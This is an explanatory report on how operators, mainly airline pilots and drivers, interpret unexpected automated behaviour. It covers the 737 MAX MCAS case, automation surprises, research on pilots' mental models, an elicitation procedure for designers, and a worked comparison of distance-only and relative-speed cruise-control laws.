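# How operators interpret automated behaviour they cannot immediately explain, and how to design for it

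## What an operator of automated systems sees and must judge

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and can intervene, while the machine handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do drivers using adaptive cruise control, power station control room staff, and people who look after teams of robots. These people, known generally as operators, sometimes see the automation do something they did not expect and cannot explain. They must then judge whether it is sound, faulty, or following a rule nobody told them about. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, have examined this judgement since at least the early 1980s, mostly in aviation and process plants.

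Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. The aircraft had a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had included it to make the new model handle like the older 737. The crew did not know it existed. During the flight, a sensor on the left side was sending wrong values for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The crew armed MCAS when they raised the flaps after take-off, and it began to push the nose down in response to those values.

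The obvious response when the nose is driven down is to pull back on the control column. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, explains what that does. An electric motor moves the stabiliser, and the autopilot, the speed trim system and MCAS can all drive it. If the autopilot drives the nose down in error, pulling back trips a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the motor. MCAS disables that switch while it is active, because its purpose is to add forward pressure on the column when the pilot is pulling back. Pulling back therefore stops the motor when the autopilot is driving it, but not when MCAS is. A pilot who does not know which program is driving the motor cannot predict whether pulling back will stop it, so behaviour that the engineers could predict looked random from the cockpit.

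The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations by trimming the nose back up with a thumb switch after each one. He never said what he was doing, and may not have been fully aware of it. He then handed control to the first officer, who perhaps knew nothing about the trimming. The first officer did not trim enough to hold the nose up.

### The basic terms

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of human factors researchers, defines supervisory control in a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the operator sets the starting conditions, adjusts them from time to time and receives information from a computer, which closes the control loop by sensing, acting, sensing the result and correcting. The broad sense also covers a computer that turns a command into detailed actions without checking the result.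 The two can look identical to the operator, because everything passes through the computer either way. The report's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the door-open button to reverse the automatic closing. Like any operator, the attendant repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening where necessary and learning for next time. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes an operator who is monitoring as "on the loop". A driver working the clutch in stop-and-go traffic is in the loop, and someone asleep while the coffee machine runs on its timer is out of it.

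Operators nearly always supervise dynamic systems, whose present state depends on their past, so an action takes effect over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants, gives the example of moving a process to a new level of output. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new value, while a novice reacts to each reading and makes the output swing above and below the target. The delay also matters when judging automation, because an action can look wrong when it happens and turn out to be right half a minute later.

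An automated system's mode determines which rule it follows and what a given input does. Wiener's *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (1993) reprints an airline pilot's account of an approach to Atlanta with the autopilot following the radio beam to the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading, in case they had to abandon the landing, and pushed it in slightly too far. That switched the autopilot to heading hold, in which it keeps a fixed compass heading and ignores the beam. The aircraft drifted right, towards the approach path of the parallel runway. One of the bars that pilots steer by stayed centred because the aircraft was exactly on its heading. A small text label had changed, but neither pilot noticed. According to Barshi, an unnoticed heading mode probably also contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983.

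A mental model is an operator's beliefs about how the automation and the system it controls work, which the operator uses to predict their behaviour. A 737 pilot might believe that pulling back stops a runaway stabiliser, which is correct for the autopilot but not for MCAS. According to Barshi and colleagues, such gaps arise because designers build a machine more complicated than their original idea of it, and the displays and manuals then leave out most of the machine. The operator builds a model from what remains, and that model fades with disuse, fatigue and stress.

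An automation surprise occurs when the automation acts, or fails to act, contrary to what the operator expects. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) draw on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from airline crews. They found the risk greatest when three things coincide: the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the automation is doing and will do is weak. Crews usually discover the mismatch when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that report the automation's state. The Atlanta pilot likewise looked at the mode label only after the aircraft failed to begin its descent.

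Calibrated trust means relying on automation as far as its reliability in the situation warrants. A driver who leaves lane-keeping on along a well-marked motorway, and takes the wheel where roadworks have covered the markings, is well calibrated. Lee and See, in their research review *Trust in automation*, call the errors on either side overtrust and distrust. They distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, since an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Workload also affects reliance. Bainbridge cites an older study in which people let the computer carry on when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

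### Guessing the rule from the behaviour

An operator who sees an automated system behave oddly tries to infer the rule that produced the behaviour. The rule is in software, and most of the sensor data feeding it never reaches a display. The operator can see the behaviour and a few labels and numbers, and may have only seconds to interpret them.

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines, is the usual source for the questions pilots ask when they cannot explain what the automation is doing. The pilots in the study were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. NASA's slides on *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit* list three questions: why did it do that, what is it doing now, and what will it do next?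 Barshi and colleagues add a fourth, how did I get here? The decision to intervene depends most on what the automation will do next. A pilot who is sure that the aircraft will level off at the right altitude can wait for the explanation. On the 737 MAX, a pilot who did not know which program was moving the stabiliser could not tell what it was doing or what it would do next.

Operators can usefully call automation "sound" if it will cope when left alone and "faulty" if it will not, whichever component is to blame. By this definition MCAS was faulty, even though it did what its program specified, because the program had bad data.

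Operators can mistake a sound action for a fault when they cannot see the reason for it, and they can also mistake a faulty action for a sound one. Sheridan and Hennessy include a diagram of the parts of a task that the computer can reach but the operator cannot see. A note on the diagram warns that if the computer acts there without explanation, the operator will take the action for an error. This warning rests on expert judgement rather than an experiment.

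Conversely, a fault can look like normal operation. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller can hide a failure by continually correcting for it, so no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Woods and Sarter describe this happening when ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft. The autopilot compensates without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of its authority, so the crew takes over late, with the controls already far from neutral.

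Designers install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria. Bainbridge concluded that no one can therefore verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and someone whose judgement was not good enough to make those decisions is poorly placed to do that.

### Four outcomes

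Whatever the operator concludes, they must either leave the automation alone or step in. Intervention may or may not actually be needed, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Operator leaves it alone | Operator intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound:** the automation would have coped | Correct reliance | Unnecessary intervention (false positive) |
| **Faulty:** the automation was not going to cope | Miss | Needed intervention |

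*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) gives a clear example of unnecessary intervention. People supervising a team of robots could remove obstacles from the robots' path. Because the researchers knew what the robots had detected, they could count a false positive whenever all the nearby robots had already detected the obstacle and would have avoided it. In ordinary work, operators who step in never find out what would have happened otherwise, so they learn nothing from an unnecessary intervention and may even feel that they prevented an accident.

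Misses cause the accidents people remember. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Unnecessary interventions do less harm each time and are easier to overlook. They waste the operator's attention and the automation's benefit; in some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers altogether. They can also do damage, because taking over a dynamic system disturbs it. An operator who is out of practice may make the process oscillate, and Bainbridge noted that it is then hard to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or the operator's own correction.

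A rough calculation shows why sensible operators will fairly often intervene when they do not need to. Let *p* be the probability that the automation will not cope, *M* the harm from a miss and *U* the harm from an unnecessary intervention. Suppose that stepping in always works and does no harm when it is needed. Waiting then causes an average harm of *pM* and stepping in causes (1 − *p*)*U*, so stepping in does less harm on average when *p* exceeds *U*/(*U* + *M*). If a miss is fifty times as harmful as an unnecessary intervention, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Stepping in at exactly that threshold is a sound decision, even though it will be unnecessary about 98 times in 100.

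The weak point is *p*, which in practice the operator has to estimate from a mental model. A wrong model can leave the operator confident in a wrong estimate. The assumption that stepping in always works is also optimistic, as the ice example suggests. An operator who always intervenes never misses, so a fair test of a design has to count both misses and unnecessary interventions, as signal detection measures do.

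### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that designers who think of operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, then leave operators with this judgement and whatever else they could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers often give little thought to supporting them. In practice, operators watch the automation and take over when it fails.

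Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. It also requires knowledge of the process, which people retain by using it and getting feedback. Finally, operators need to know what the plant has been doing recently and where it is heading. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have time to do that. Something is probably wrong with the process by then, so the job requires more skill than usual, even though the operator has had less practice.

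Watching an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

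The most successful automated systems, where operators rarely need to step in, may therefore need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants at the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The argument is still the starting point for *The ironies of human factors* (2025), but some parts of it have held up better than others. The NASA slides, citing later work on airline pilots, report that well-learned hand-eye skills persist without regular practice, while recalling procedures and reasoning through a problem require it. This weakens the point about manual skill but not the point about thinking, which is the one that matters when a machine does something the operator cannot explain.

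Wiener's 1993 report also describes a simulator comparison of crews in two related airliners, one with a traditional cockpit and one highly automated. It found no significant difference in how serious the crews' errors were, which was evidence against Wiener's suspicion that automation replaces small errors with large ones. The finding is weaker evidence about Bainbridge's claim, which concerns the rare occasions when an operator must take over. According to Woods and Sarter, the damage stays limited because operators' expertise usually makes up for clumsy design, and only an unlucky combination of circumstances turns a misunderstanding into an accident.

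Someone designing or assessing an automated system must first find out what operators believe about it, because its behaviour surprises them when it contradicts those beliefs. The next step is to work out which control actions will look wrong to people who hold those beliefs, and to predict when they will intervene unnecessarily. It is worth changing how the machine moves, what the display shows, which modes it has and how operators train only after this is done. The designer then has to test whether operators can tell sound behaviour from faulty behaviour, because a change that only made them more trusting would reduce unnecessary interventions but also make them miss more faults.

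## Finding out how operators explain behaviour they did not expect

Accident records are a poor guide to what operators believe. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint government and industry body that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration, reviewed data on accidents, incidents and ordinary flights, and counted errors including mode selection and programming errors. A count of mode selection errors doesn't show whether a pilot pressed the wrong button or misunderstood what the mode does. To find out, someone has to ask pilots. The simplest way is to describe an event in which the automation worked properly but surprised the crew, and ask them why it happened.

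### Five events and 202 pilots

For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire of this kind. It had two versions with three events each, and both included the take-off event. The researchers asked pilots for as many different explanations as they could think of, whether or not the event could happen on their own aircraft. They discarded 24 unclear or incomplete questionnaires, leaving 178.

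| What happened | Why | All explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn towards the radio beam along the runway centreline, the aircraft flew through the beam and came back from the other side | It was too fast, too close in and at too steep an angle to turn in time | 83% | 9% |
| With a hill ahead, the pilot engaged the autopilot just after take-off and selected a heading 10 degrees to one side, but the aircraft climbed straight on | The autopilot holds the take-off track up to a certain altitude | 48% | 32% |
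| As the aircraft was about to level off, the pilot set a new altitude below it, and it kept climbing | It was already in altitude capture mode, which does not respond to a new altitude | 49% | 42% |
| The pilot correctly entered a change of runway, but the aircraft stayed on its old heading | The change left a gap in the stored route, so the computer kept to the last good heading | 29% | 58% |
| The pilot correctly programmed the descent, but the aircraft missed the altitude limits on the way down | Its position, height and speed did not allow it to meet them | 21% | 61% |

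The remaining pilots gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable explanations. The researchers accepted explanations they scored as "complete", which showed how the conditions led the automation to act as it did, and "correct", which named the right cause without showing how it led to the behaviour. They did not accept answers that suggested a remedy instead of a cause, overlooked the conditions in the question or made no sense. They scored implausible causes as "wrong", along with blank answers and those where the pilot said they did not know.

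The percentage of complete and correct answers ranged from 21% to 83%. The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those figures are numbers of pilots from the results table, and the 86 comes from the take-off event, which twice as many pilots answered.

The easiest event was one that can also happen when a pilot flies by hand. Manual flying has no equivalent of an autopilot that will not turn after take-off or does not respond to a new altitude, so the pilot has to remember the rule, with little help from the cockpit. Most aircraft do not show the altitude at which the autopilot can start to turn, and the altitude at which capture begins varies between flights. The two hardest events depend on data and calculations inside the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and works out the flight path. The runway change is especially confusing because the same entry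 works if the pilot makes it before a point that both approaches share.

Mauro and colleagues conclude that understanding falls as the automation gets more complex. They are probably right, but they used only five events and judged the complexity themselves. Their questions also differ in how much of the answer they reveal. The radio beam question mentions a sharp turn, which is most of the answer, while the descent question gives no height, speed or wind.

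The captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418, but rank, hours, years of flying and source of training did not predict who could explain the events. Pilots who rated the flight management system as more predictable were better at explaining them, though this may only mean that the system seems predictable to people who understand it.

The paper gives no examples of the wrong answers. The "wrong" category also includes pilots who admitted they did not know, so the scores cannot show how many were confidently mistaken. This matters to designers because pilots who know they do not understand something will probably be more careful with it.

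### The beliefs behind the surprises

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of the Boeing 737-300's flight management system that examine pilots' beliefs more directly. Pilots instruct the system through a keyboard unit, which holds the planned route, and through a panel of knobs and buttons for immediate targets such as a heading or an altitude.

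They began by surveying 887 pilots at one airline, of whom 135 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they still did not understand. The survey also asked for descriptions of particular surprises, which were more useful. Vertical navigation, in which the computer manages climbs and descents, produced the most reports. In 25 of them, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did to follow that path. Another 28 reports concerned modes that changed without a command from the crew. Because only 15 per cent of pilots replied, these counts show what kinds of surprise occur but not how common they are.

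One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but the controller told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the crew worked out why and started down, the aircraft was well above its planned path. To get back to it, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute, which set off an air traffic control alert.

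Other pilots were surprised because the aircraft does not start its programmed descent until someone sets a lower altitude on the panel. AeroSafety World (2008) reports Boeing research that found a matching false belief among some pilots, who assume that the vertical navigation modes always take their altitude targets from the flight plan. Boeing also found that pilots miss 30–40 per cent of mode changes on the main flight display, even though a green box briefly highlights each one. A pilot with this false belief may therefore notice little that would correct it.

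Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews converting to the 737-300 over 15 training sessions. The crews learned the standard procedures fairly quickly. But a pilot might be able to describe how the autothrottle controls engine power during take-off and still be unable to work out what that meant for an abandoned take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and a questionnaire that tests only factual recall will not detect it.

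For the third study, 20 pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the controller. The researchers had built the flight around problems from the earlier studies, so every pilot had to deal with them. During quiet periods, the researchers asked the pilots questions.

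Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Most answered that they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, and only three of those 16 realised the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who included the step, one believed it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

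The researchers also asked pilots how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway beams, as a pilot might need to do quickly to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots knew all three ways. Pilots also suggested three methods that do not work. Six thought they could press the approach button again, five would have engaged another vertical mode, and four would have chosen another lateral mode.

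The pilots' predictions were no better. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode labels that appear during the take-off run. Eight engaged the approach mode without first lowering the altitude set on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. When the researchers cut off the beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice that its indications had disappeared, although they were looking straight at the display.

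One pilot remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspect that many pilots are overconfident, because the simulator exposed more problems, and worse ones, than the surveys had suggested. They did not ask pilots to rate their confidence, but inferred this by comparing different groups of pilots. Still, they offer a plausible explanation, which is that pilots get by with a few familiar methods and rarely meet a situation that exposes the gaps in their knowledge.

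This could also explain an apparent conflict in the evidence on experience. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who averaged about three surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of these surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state. Pilots with less flying experience were surprised more often. If experienced pilots learn to avoid the parts of the system they do not understand, they will have fewer surprises without being any better at explaining them.

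### What puzzled operators do

Puzzled pilots seldom work out what went wrong. Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, had 12 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight containing three events likely to lead them into errors. The pilots often noticed the problem late, and they rarely tried to diagnose it because they lacked the knowledge and had little time. Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, ran a simulation with 12 Boeing 747-400 pilots and attributed part of the delay to how the cockpit gives feedback. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, also found in an Airbus A320 simulation that interventions could come late or not at all. These results are not evidence that operators choose to wait and see how a problem develops, because a pilot cannot make that choice before noticing the problem.

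There is better evidence that operators reprogram the automation. Woods and Sarter heard of many incidents in which pilots spent too long trying to make one mode do what they wanted when a more direct method was available. When asked why they had not switched the automation off, pilots typically answered that it had not done what it was supposed to, so they had tried to make it do so. In the 2007 simulator study, pilots likewise relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error.

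Many operators also blame a fault. In the same Dutch survey, 180 pilots reported their most recent surprise, and 63 per cent of them named a system malfunction as one of the causes (De Boer and Dekker, 2017, *Models of Automation Surprise*). Because aircraft systems are very reliable, De Boer and Dekker think that in most of these cases the system worked and the pilot misunderstood it. They are probably right about many of them, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody could check the answers against maintenance records.

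The evidence that operators attribute intentions to the machine is weak. In the Los Angeles simulation, there were 11 cases in which pilots entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would achieve it. Sarter and Woods compare this to giving a fellow pilot a new altitude, which a person could act on without further instruction. They also offer the simpler explanation that the keyboard and the buttons that activate the modes are in different places.

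Some pilots disconnect the automation completely. One crew in the 737-300 survey was on final approach when the controller told them to stop descending and turn left through 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and then heading select, but neither engaged, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. A less drastic response, common when time is short, is to switch from the keyboard to the panel, where a command takes fewer steps and the automation does only what the pilots have just asked. This gets the aircraft where it needs to go, but the crew do not learn why the original command failed.

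### Complacency or sensemaking

Human factors researchers disagree about why automation surprises operators. De Boer and Dekker describe one account, from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, in which operators trust the automation too much and stop checking it properly. In this account, operators become more complacent the longer the automation runs without an obvious error, though a single contradiction can reduce their trust considerably.

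In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) describe "re-framing", in which a person tries to fill the gap between what they expected and what they observed. Operators interpret what they see using their current understanding, so they can overlook cues that do not fit it. When the mismatch becomes too large to overlook, they have to form a new understanding, often from ambiguous information and while they have other work to do.

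De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions from these accounts and compared them with the survey.

| | Complacency predicts | Sensemaking predicts | The survey found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | It can fall considerably | It need not fall | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a marked fall |
| Who notices | An alert or a colleague | The operator | 89% noticed it themselves, 7% had an alert and 5% heard from the other pilot |
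| Main cause | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in that situation | 63% named a malfunction, 24% a wrong manual input and 19% a lack of knowledge; too much trust made up 12% of all the reasons given |

They conclude that sensemaking fits better on all three counts. The result on trust is fairly convincing, even though pilots were recalling their own reactions. The other two results are weaker. The questionnaire was about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so it covered surprises the pilot noticed, whereas complacency typically results in nobody noticing.

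The percentages for causes also have different bases. The 12 per cent for too much trust is 38 of the 315 reasons that pilots gave, whereas the 63 per cent for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21 per cent. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, which the paper does not make clear, pilots blamed too much trust about as often as lack of knowledge. If so, the case for sensemaking depends on treating "malfunction" as a sign of misunderstanding. Answers to a separate question, about surprises in general, slightly support that case. On a six-point scale of how often each cause is involved, lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9.

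If the main problem is complacency, the designer's priority is to keep operators checking, and alerts should help. If the main problem is sensemaking, the priority is to make the automation easier to understand and to give operators practice with ambiguous and conflicting information. The errors with the approach mode favour the second course, since an alert would not have told those pilots how to get out of the mode. De Boer and Dekker also quote the 2013 working group's finding that training had not completely eliminated errors with flight management systems, which is a reason to change the design as well as train operators.

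Evidence that practice of this kind improves performance is still limited. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, taught a problem-solving strategy for unclear situations and tested it in a simulator with 14 Airbus crews. Trained crews did more to prepare for what might happen next. Several behaviours were associated with better performance, but these associations were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

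### A short elicitation procedure

A designer can combine Mauro and colleagues' written questions with the predictions that Sarter and Woods asked for. Half a dozen events and about 20 operators are enough for a useful first round.

1. Choose the events. Incident reports and operators' own stories are good sources, as are any rules in the automation that have no counterpart in manual control. Include a few real faults. Mauro and colleagues used only events in which the automation was working properly, so "it's broken" was never the right answer.

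2. Write the answers beforehand, with an engineer who knows the software. Mauro and colleagues list what a pilot should know about any mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what target it is pursuing, and what it does when it reaches the target or fails to. An answer that covers these four points is complete.

3. Show the operator what they would see at that moment and nothing more. Ask what the system will do next if they leave it alone, then why it is behaving as it is, and then how sure they are of each answer. It is best to ask for the prediction first, because working out an explanation may change it.

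4. Score the cause and the prediction separately, and keep "don't know" apart from "wrong". An operator with the right cause and the wrong prediction may have inert knowledge. One with the right prediction and the wrong cause will cope until the circumstances change, like the pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle only because it was standard procedure.

5. List the wrong answers that operators gave with confidence, in their own words. These beliefs are likely to lead to unnecessary interventions and misses.

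Questions can distort the result. Sarter and Woods warn that when a simulation is stopped to ask about something, the operator learns that it matters, which they might not have realised on their own. For the most important events, it is better to build the problem into a simulated run so that an operator who understands it will act differently from one who does not, and to ask about it afterwards. The questions are still necessary because some operators will do the right thing for the wrong reason.

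A sample of 20 operators is large enough to find common mistakes. If one operator in ten holds a particular wrong belief, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen operators holds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With ten operators it is 65 per cent. But a sample of 20 is too small to show how common the belief is. If two of the 20 hold it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 per cent.

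## Finding which control actions will look wrong, with distance-only control as the example

Questionnaires and simulator runs show what operators believe. An engineer can also predict many surprises on paper from the control law, which is the rule that turns measurements into commands. To do this, the engineer compares the information the rule uses with what the operator can see.

Automated behaviour misleads operators for three main reasons. The controller may ignore something the operator can see, such as how fast the car in front is moving. It may use something the operator cannot see, such as where another aircraft was a minute and a half ago. Or the controlled system may respond slowly, or in the wrong direction at first, so that a correct action appears to fail.

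The right change depends on which of these is responsible, so it helps to find out first. If the controller ignores something the operator can see, the operator's doubt may be justified, and the control law probably needs to change. A better display or more training would only teach people to accept a bad rule. If the controller relies on information the operator can't see, or the system responds slowly, the action may well be sound, and the operator needs some way to tell whether it is.

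### A cruise control that measures only distance

Distance-only control acts on the separation from another object and ignores how fast that separation is changing. Take a cruise control that should stay 30 m behind the car in front, and that sets its acceleration, in metres per second squared, by this law:

acceleration = 0.1 × (gap − 30 m)

Under distance-only control, the car speeds up when the gap to the car ahead is too big and slows down when it is too small. This goes badly wrong when the two cars are travelling at different speeds.

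Suppose another car pulls in 15 m ahead, travelling 5 m/s faster. The gap is 15 m short of the 30 m target, so the cruise control brakes at 1.5 m/s². The driver can see that the other car is pulling away, and that the gap will reach 30 m in three seconds if both cars hold their speed. Braking gets it there in 2.4 seconds, but by then the speed difference has grown to almost 7 m/s. The gap keeps growing to 52 m while the cruise control accelerates to catch up. About 17 seconds after the other car pulled in, the gap has shrunk to 8 m, roughly half what it was at the start.

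Now suppose a car 60 m ahead is travelling 10 m/s slower. The gap is 30 m too big, so the law accelerates the following car at 3 m/s², even though it is already catching the one in front. If the following car held its speed, it would hit the one in front after 6 seconds. Under this law, with no limits on speed or acceleration, it does so after about 4.8 seconds. The law does not brake until the gap is below 30 m, by which time the cars are closing at nearly 14 m/s.

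A speed limit doesn't prevent a collision. If the car is already at the driver's chosen speed and the cruise control cannot exceed it, the car holds that speed until the gap is 30 m, then brakes too gently. It collides after about 7 seconds, at about 3 m/s.

The reason is easy to see in the algebra. Let *x* be the gap minus 30 m. If the car in front keeps a steady speed, any acceleration by the following car reduces the gap's rate of change by the same amount per second, so

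*x*″ = −0.1*x*

This is the equation for a weight on a spring with no friction. The gap swings with a period of 2π/√0.1, or about 20 seconds, and the swings never get smaller. The car spends a quarter of each cycle braking while the gap opens and another quarter accelerating while it closes.

Relative speed supplies the missing friction. The improved law is:

acceleration = 0.1 × (gap − 30 m) + 0.3 × (rate of change of gap)

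When the faster car pulls in, the new term adds 1.5 m/s² and cancels the braking. With the slower car ahead, it subtracts 3 m/s² and cancels the acceleration. The first commands are exactly zero only because of the numbers in these examples, but the new term would reduce both for any similar numbers. In the second example the car then starts to brake, reaching about 1.8 m/s² after four seconds, and the gap never falls below about 20 m.

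| | Faster car pulls in 15 m ahead | Slower car 60 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Distance only:** first command | Brake at 1.5 m/s² | Accelerate at 3 m/s² |
| **Distance only:** what happens next | Gap swings between 8 m and 52 m | Contact after 4.8 s |
| **With relative speed:** first command | None | None |
| **With relative speed:** what happens next | Gap grows to 35 m, then settles at 30 m | Gap shrinks to 20 m, then settles at 30 m |

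Braking while the gap opens is sometimes reasonable, so a designer cannot flag every case of it. If the other car pulled in 15 m ahead and was only 1 m/s faster, the improved law would still brake, at 1.2 m/s², and most drivers would probably do the same.

A better method is to choose a reference law that uses everything the operator can see, and look for situations where the real law's command has the opposite sign. For these two laws, the signs are opposite when the gap, at its present rate of change, will reach 30 m in less than three seconds, whether it is too small and opening or too big and closing. In both examples the gap would reach 30 m in exactly three seconds, so the reference command is zero.

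### What drivers said about early cruise controls

The algebra predicts that drivers would find distance-only control confusing and sometimes frightening, but there is no known record of people saying so in an early trial. This may be because engineers understood the value of relative speed long before adaptive cruise control, which adjusts to the car in front, went on sale.

*Investigation of an inter vehicle spacing display* (Bierley, 1963), a General Motors study, is the closest to a direct comparison. It tested two meters for drivers following another car, one showing the distance to the car ahead and the other showing that distance plus the relative speed, the same combination as in the improved law. Drivers kept a steadier gap with the combined meter, which is evidence that distance alone is a poor basis for control. But the drivers were doing the controlling themselves, so the study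 does not show how people react to distance-only automation.

*Tactile controller improved car following performance* gives a reason for the unsteady following. When the relative speed is small, a driver notices nothing until the distance has changed perceptibly, and so corrects late. A driver in this position is similar to a distance-only controller.

The first of the adaptive cruise control trials here already used relative speed. Fancher, Bareket and colleagues (1995), in *Fostering Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of Forward Crash Avoidance Systems (FOCAS)*, had 36 people drive a Saab 9000 round a 55-mile route near Detroit three times: once by hand, once with ordinary cruise control and once with an adaptive system. An infrared sensor measured the distance to the car ahead, *R*, and how fast it was changing. The controller took the speed of the car ahead, *V*p, and calculated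 a target speed:

target speed = *V*p + (*R* − *R*h)/*T*

*R*h is the desired distance, which is proportional to the speed of the car ahead, and *T* is a time the designer chooses. With *R*h at 30 m and *T* at 3 seconds, the car would hold its present speed under this rule in both worked examples, as it would under the improved law.

Drivers mostly liked the system. They rated it 6.33 on a seven-point scale for how easy it was to keep a safe distance, compared with 5.86 for driving by hand and 5.14 for ordinary cruise control. When asked what bothered them, four drivers said it lost the car ahead on curves, and one asked what would indicate a malfunction. In the discussion groups, one driver said they were startled at first on entrance and exit ramps, and another had trouble with the car accelerating on exit ramps.

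A longer trial produced more complaints of this kind. *Intelligent Cruise Control Field Operational Test* (1998), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, covers 108 volunteers who each borrowed one of ten cars with adaptive cruise control for two or five weeks. They drove about 35,000 miles with the system on. When the researchers asked for improvements, 17 drivers wanted faster acceleration, 14 wanted fewer false decelerations, and 21 had no suggestions.

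Most of the false decelerations happened while passing long lorries. The sensor picked up the lorry in the next lane, and the car slowed as if the lorry were in front. The driver could see that the lane ahead was empty, and so was right to doubt that the car needed to slow. Drivers behind could see the empty lane too, and the researchers worried that someone following closely would not expect the car to slow.

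The system also tended to start slowing when a driver pulled out to pass a slower car. It measured the distance to that car but had no information about the driver's plan to pass it. Slowing was therefore the wrong action, though it would have been reasonable if the driver had been going to stay in the lane.

The system also did nothing in some situations where a driver might have expected it to brake. It did not respond to any vehicle travelling at less than 30 per cent of its own speed, so at 50 mph it would approach a car doing less than 15 mph without slowing. Fancher and colleagues explain that designers of such systems excluded stationary objects to avoid false alarms, for example from road signs. This was a sensible compromise for a sensor of that quality, but the driver still had to notice the slower vehicle and brake. One driver reported a possible near miss with a much slower vehicle,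 although the researchers could not find the event in the recorded data.

The trial also suggests the cut-in example is realistic. With the system on, the researchers counted 1,198 cut-ins above 55 mph and 425 between 35 and 55 mph, roughly one every 20 miles. They excluded cut-ins on bends, so the true rate was higher. On average, the other driver moved into the middle of the gap, so a car that pulls into a 30 m gap will typically end up 15 m ahead. Other drivers preferred to pull in when the gap was growing, which usually means the traffic ahead is moving away. A distance-only controller would probably have braked unnecessarily in many of these cases.

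None of this stopped people from using the system. About 60 per cent of drivers felt comfortable with it within a day, and more than 95 per cent within a week. The researchers admit that participants may have been more tolerant of a university prototype than of a car they had bought. Still, the results suggest that people will put up with some odd behaviour if they can see what caused it and can easily override it.

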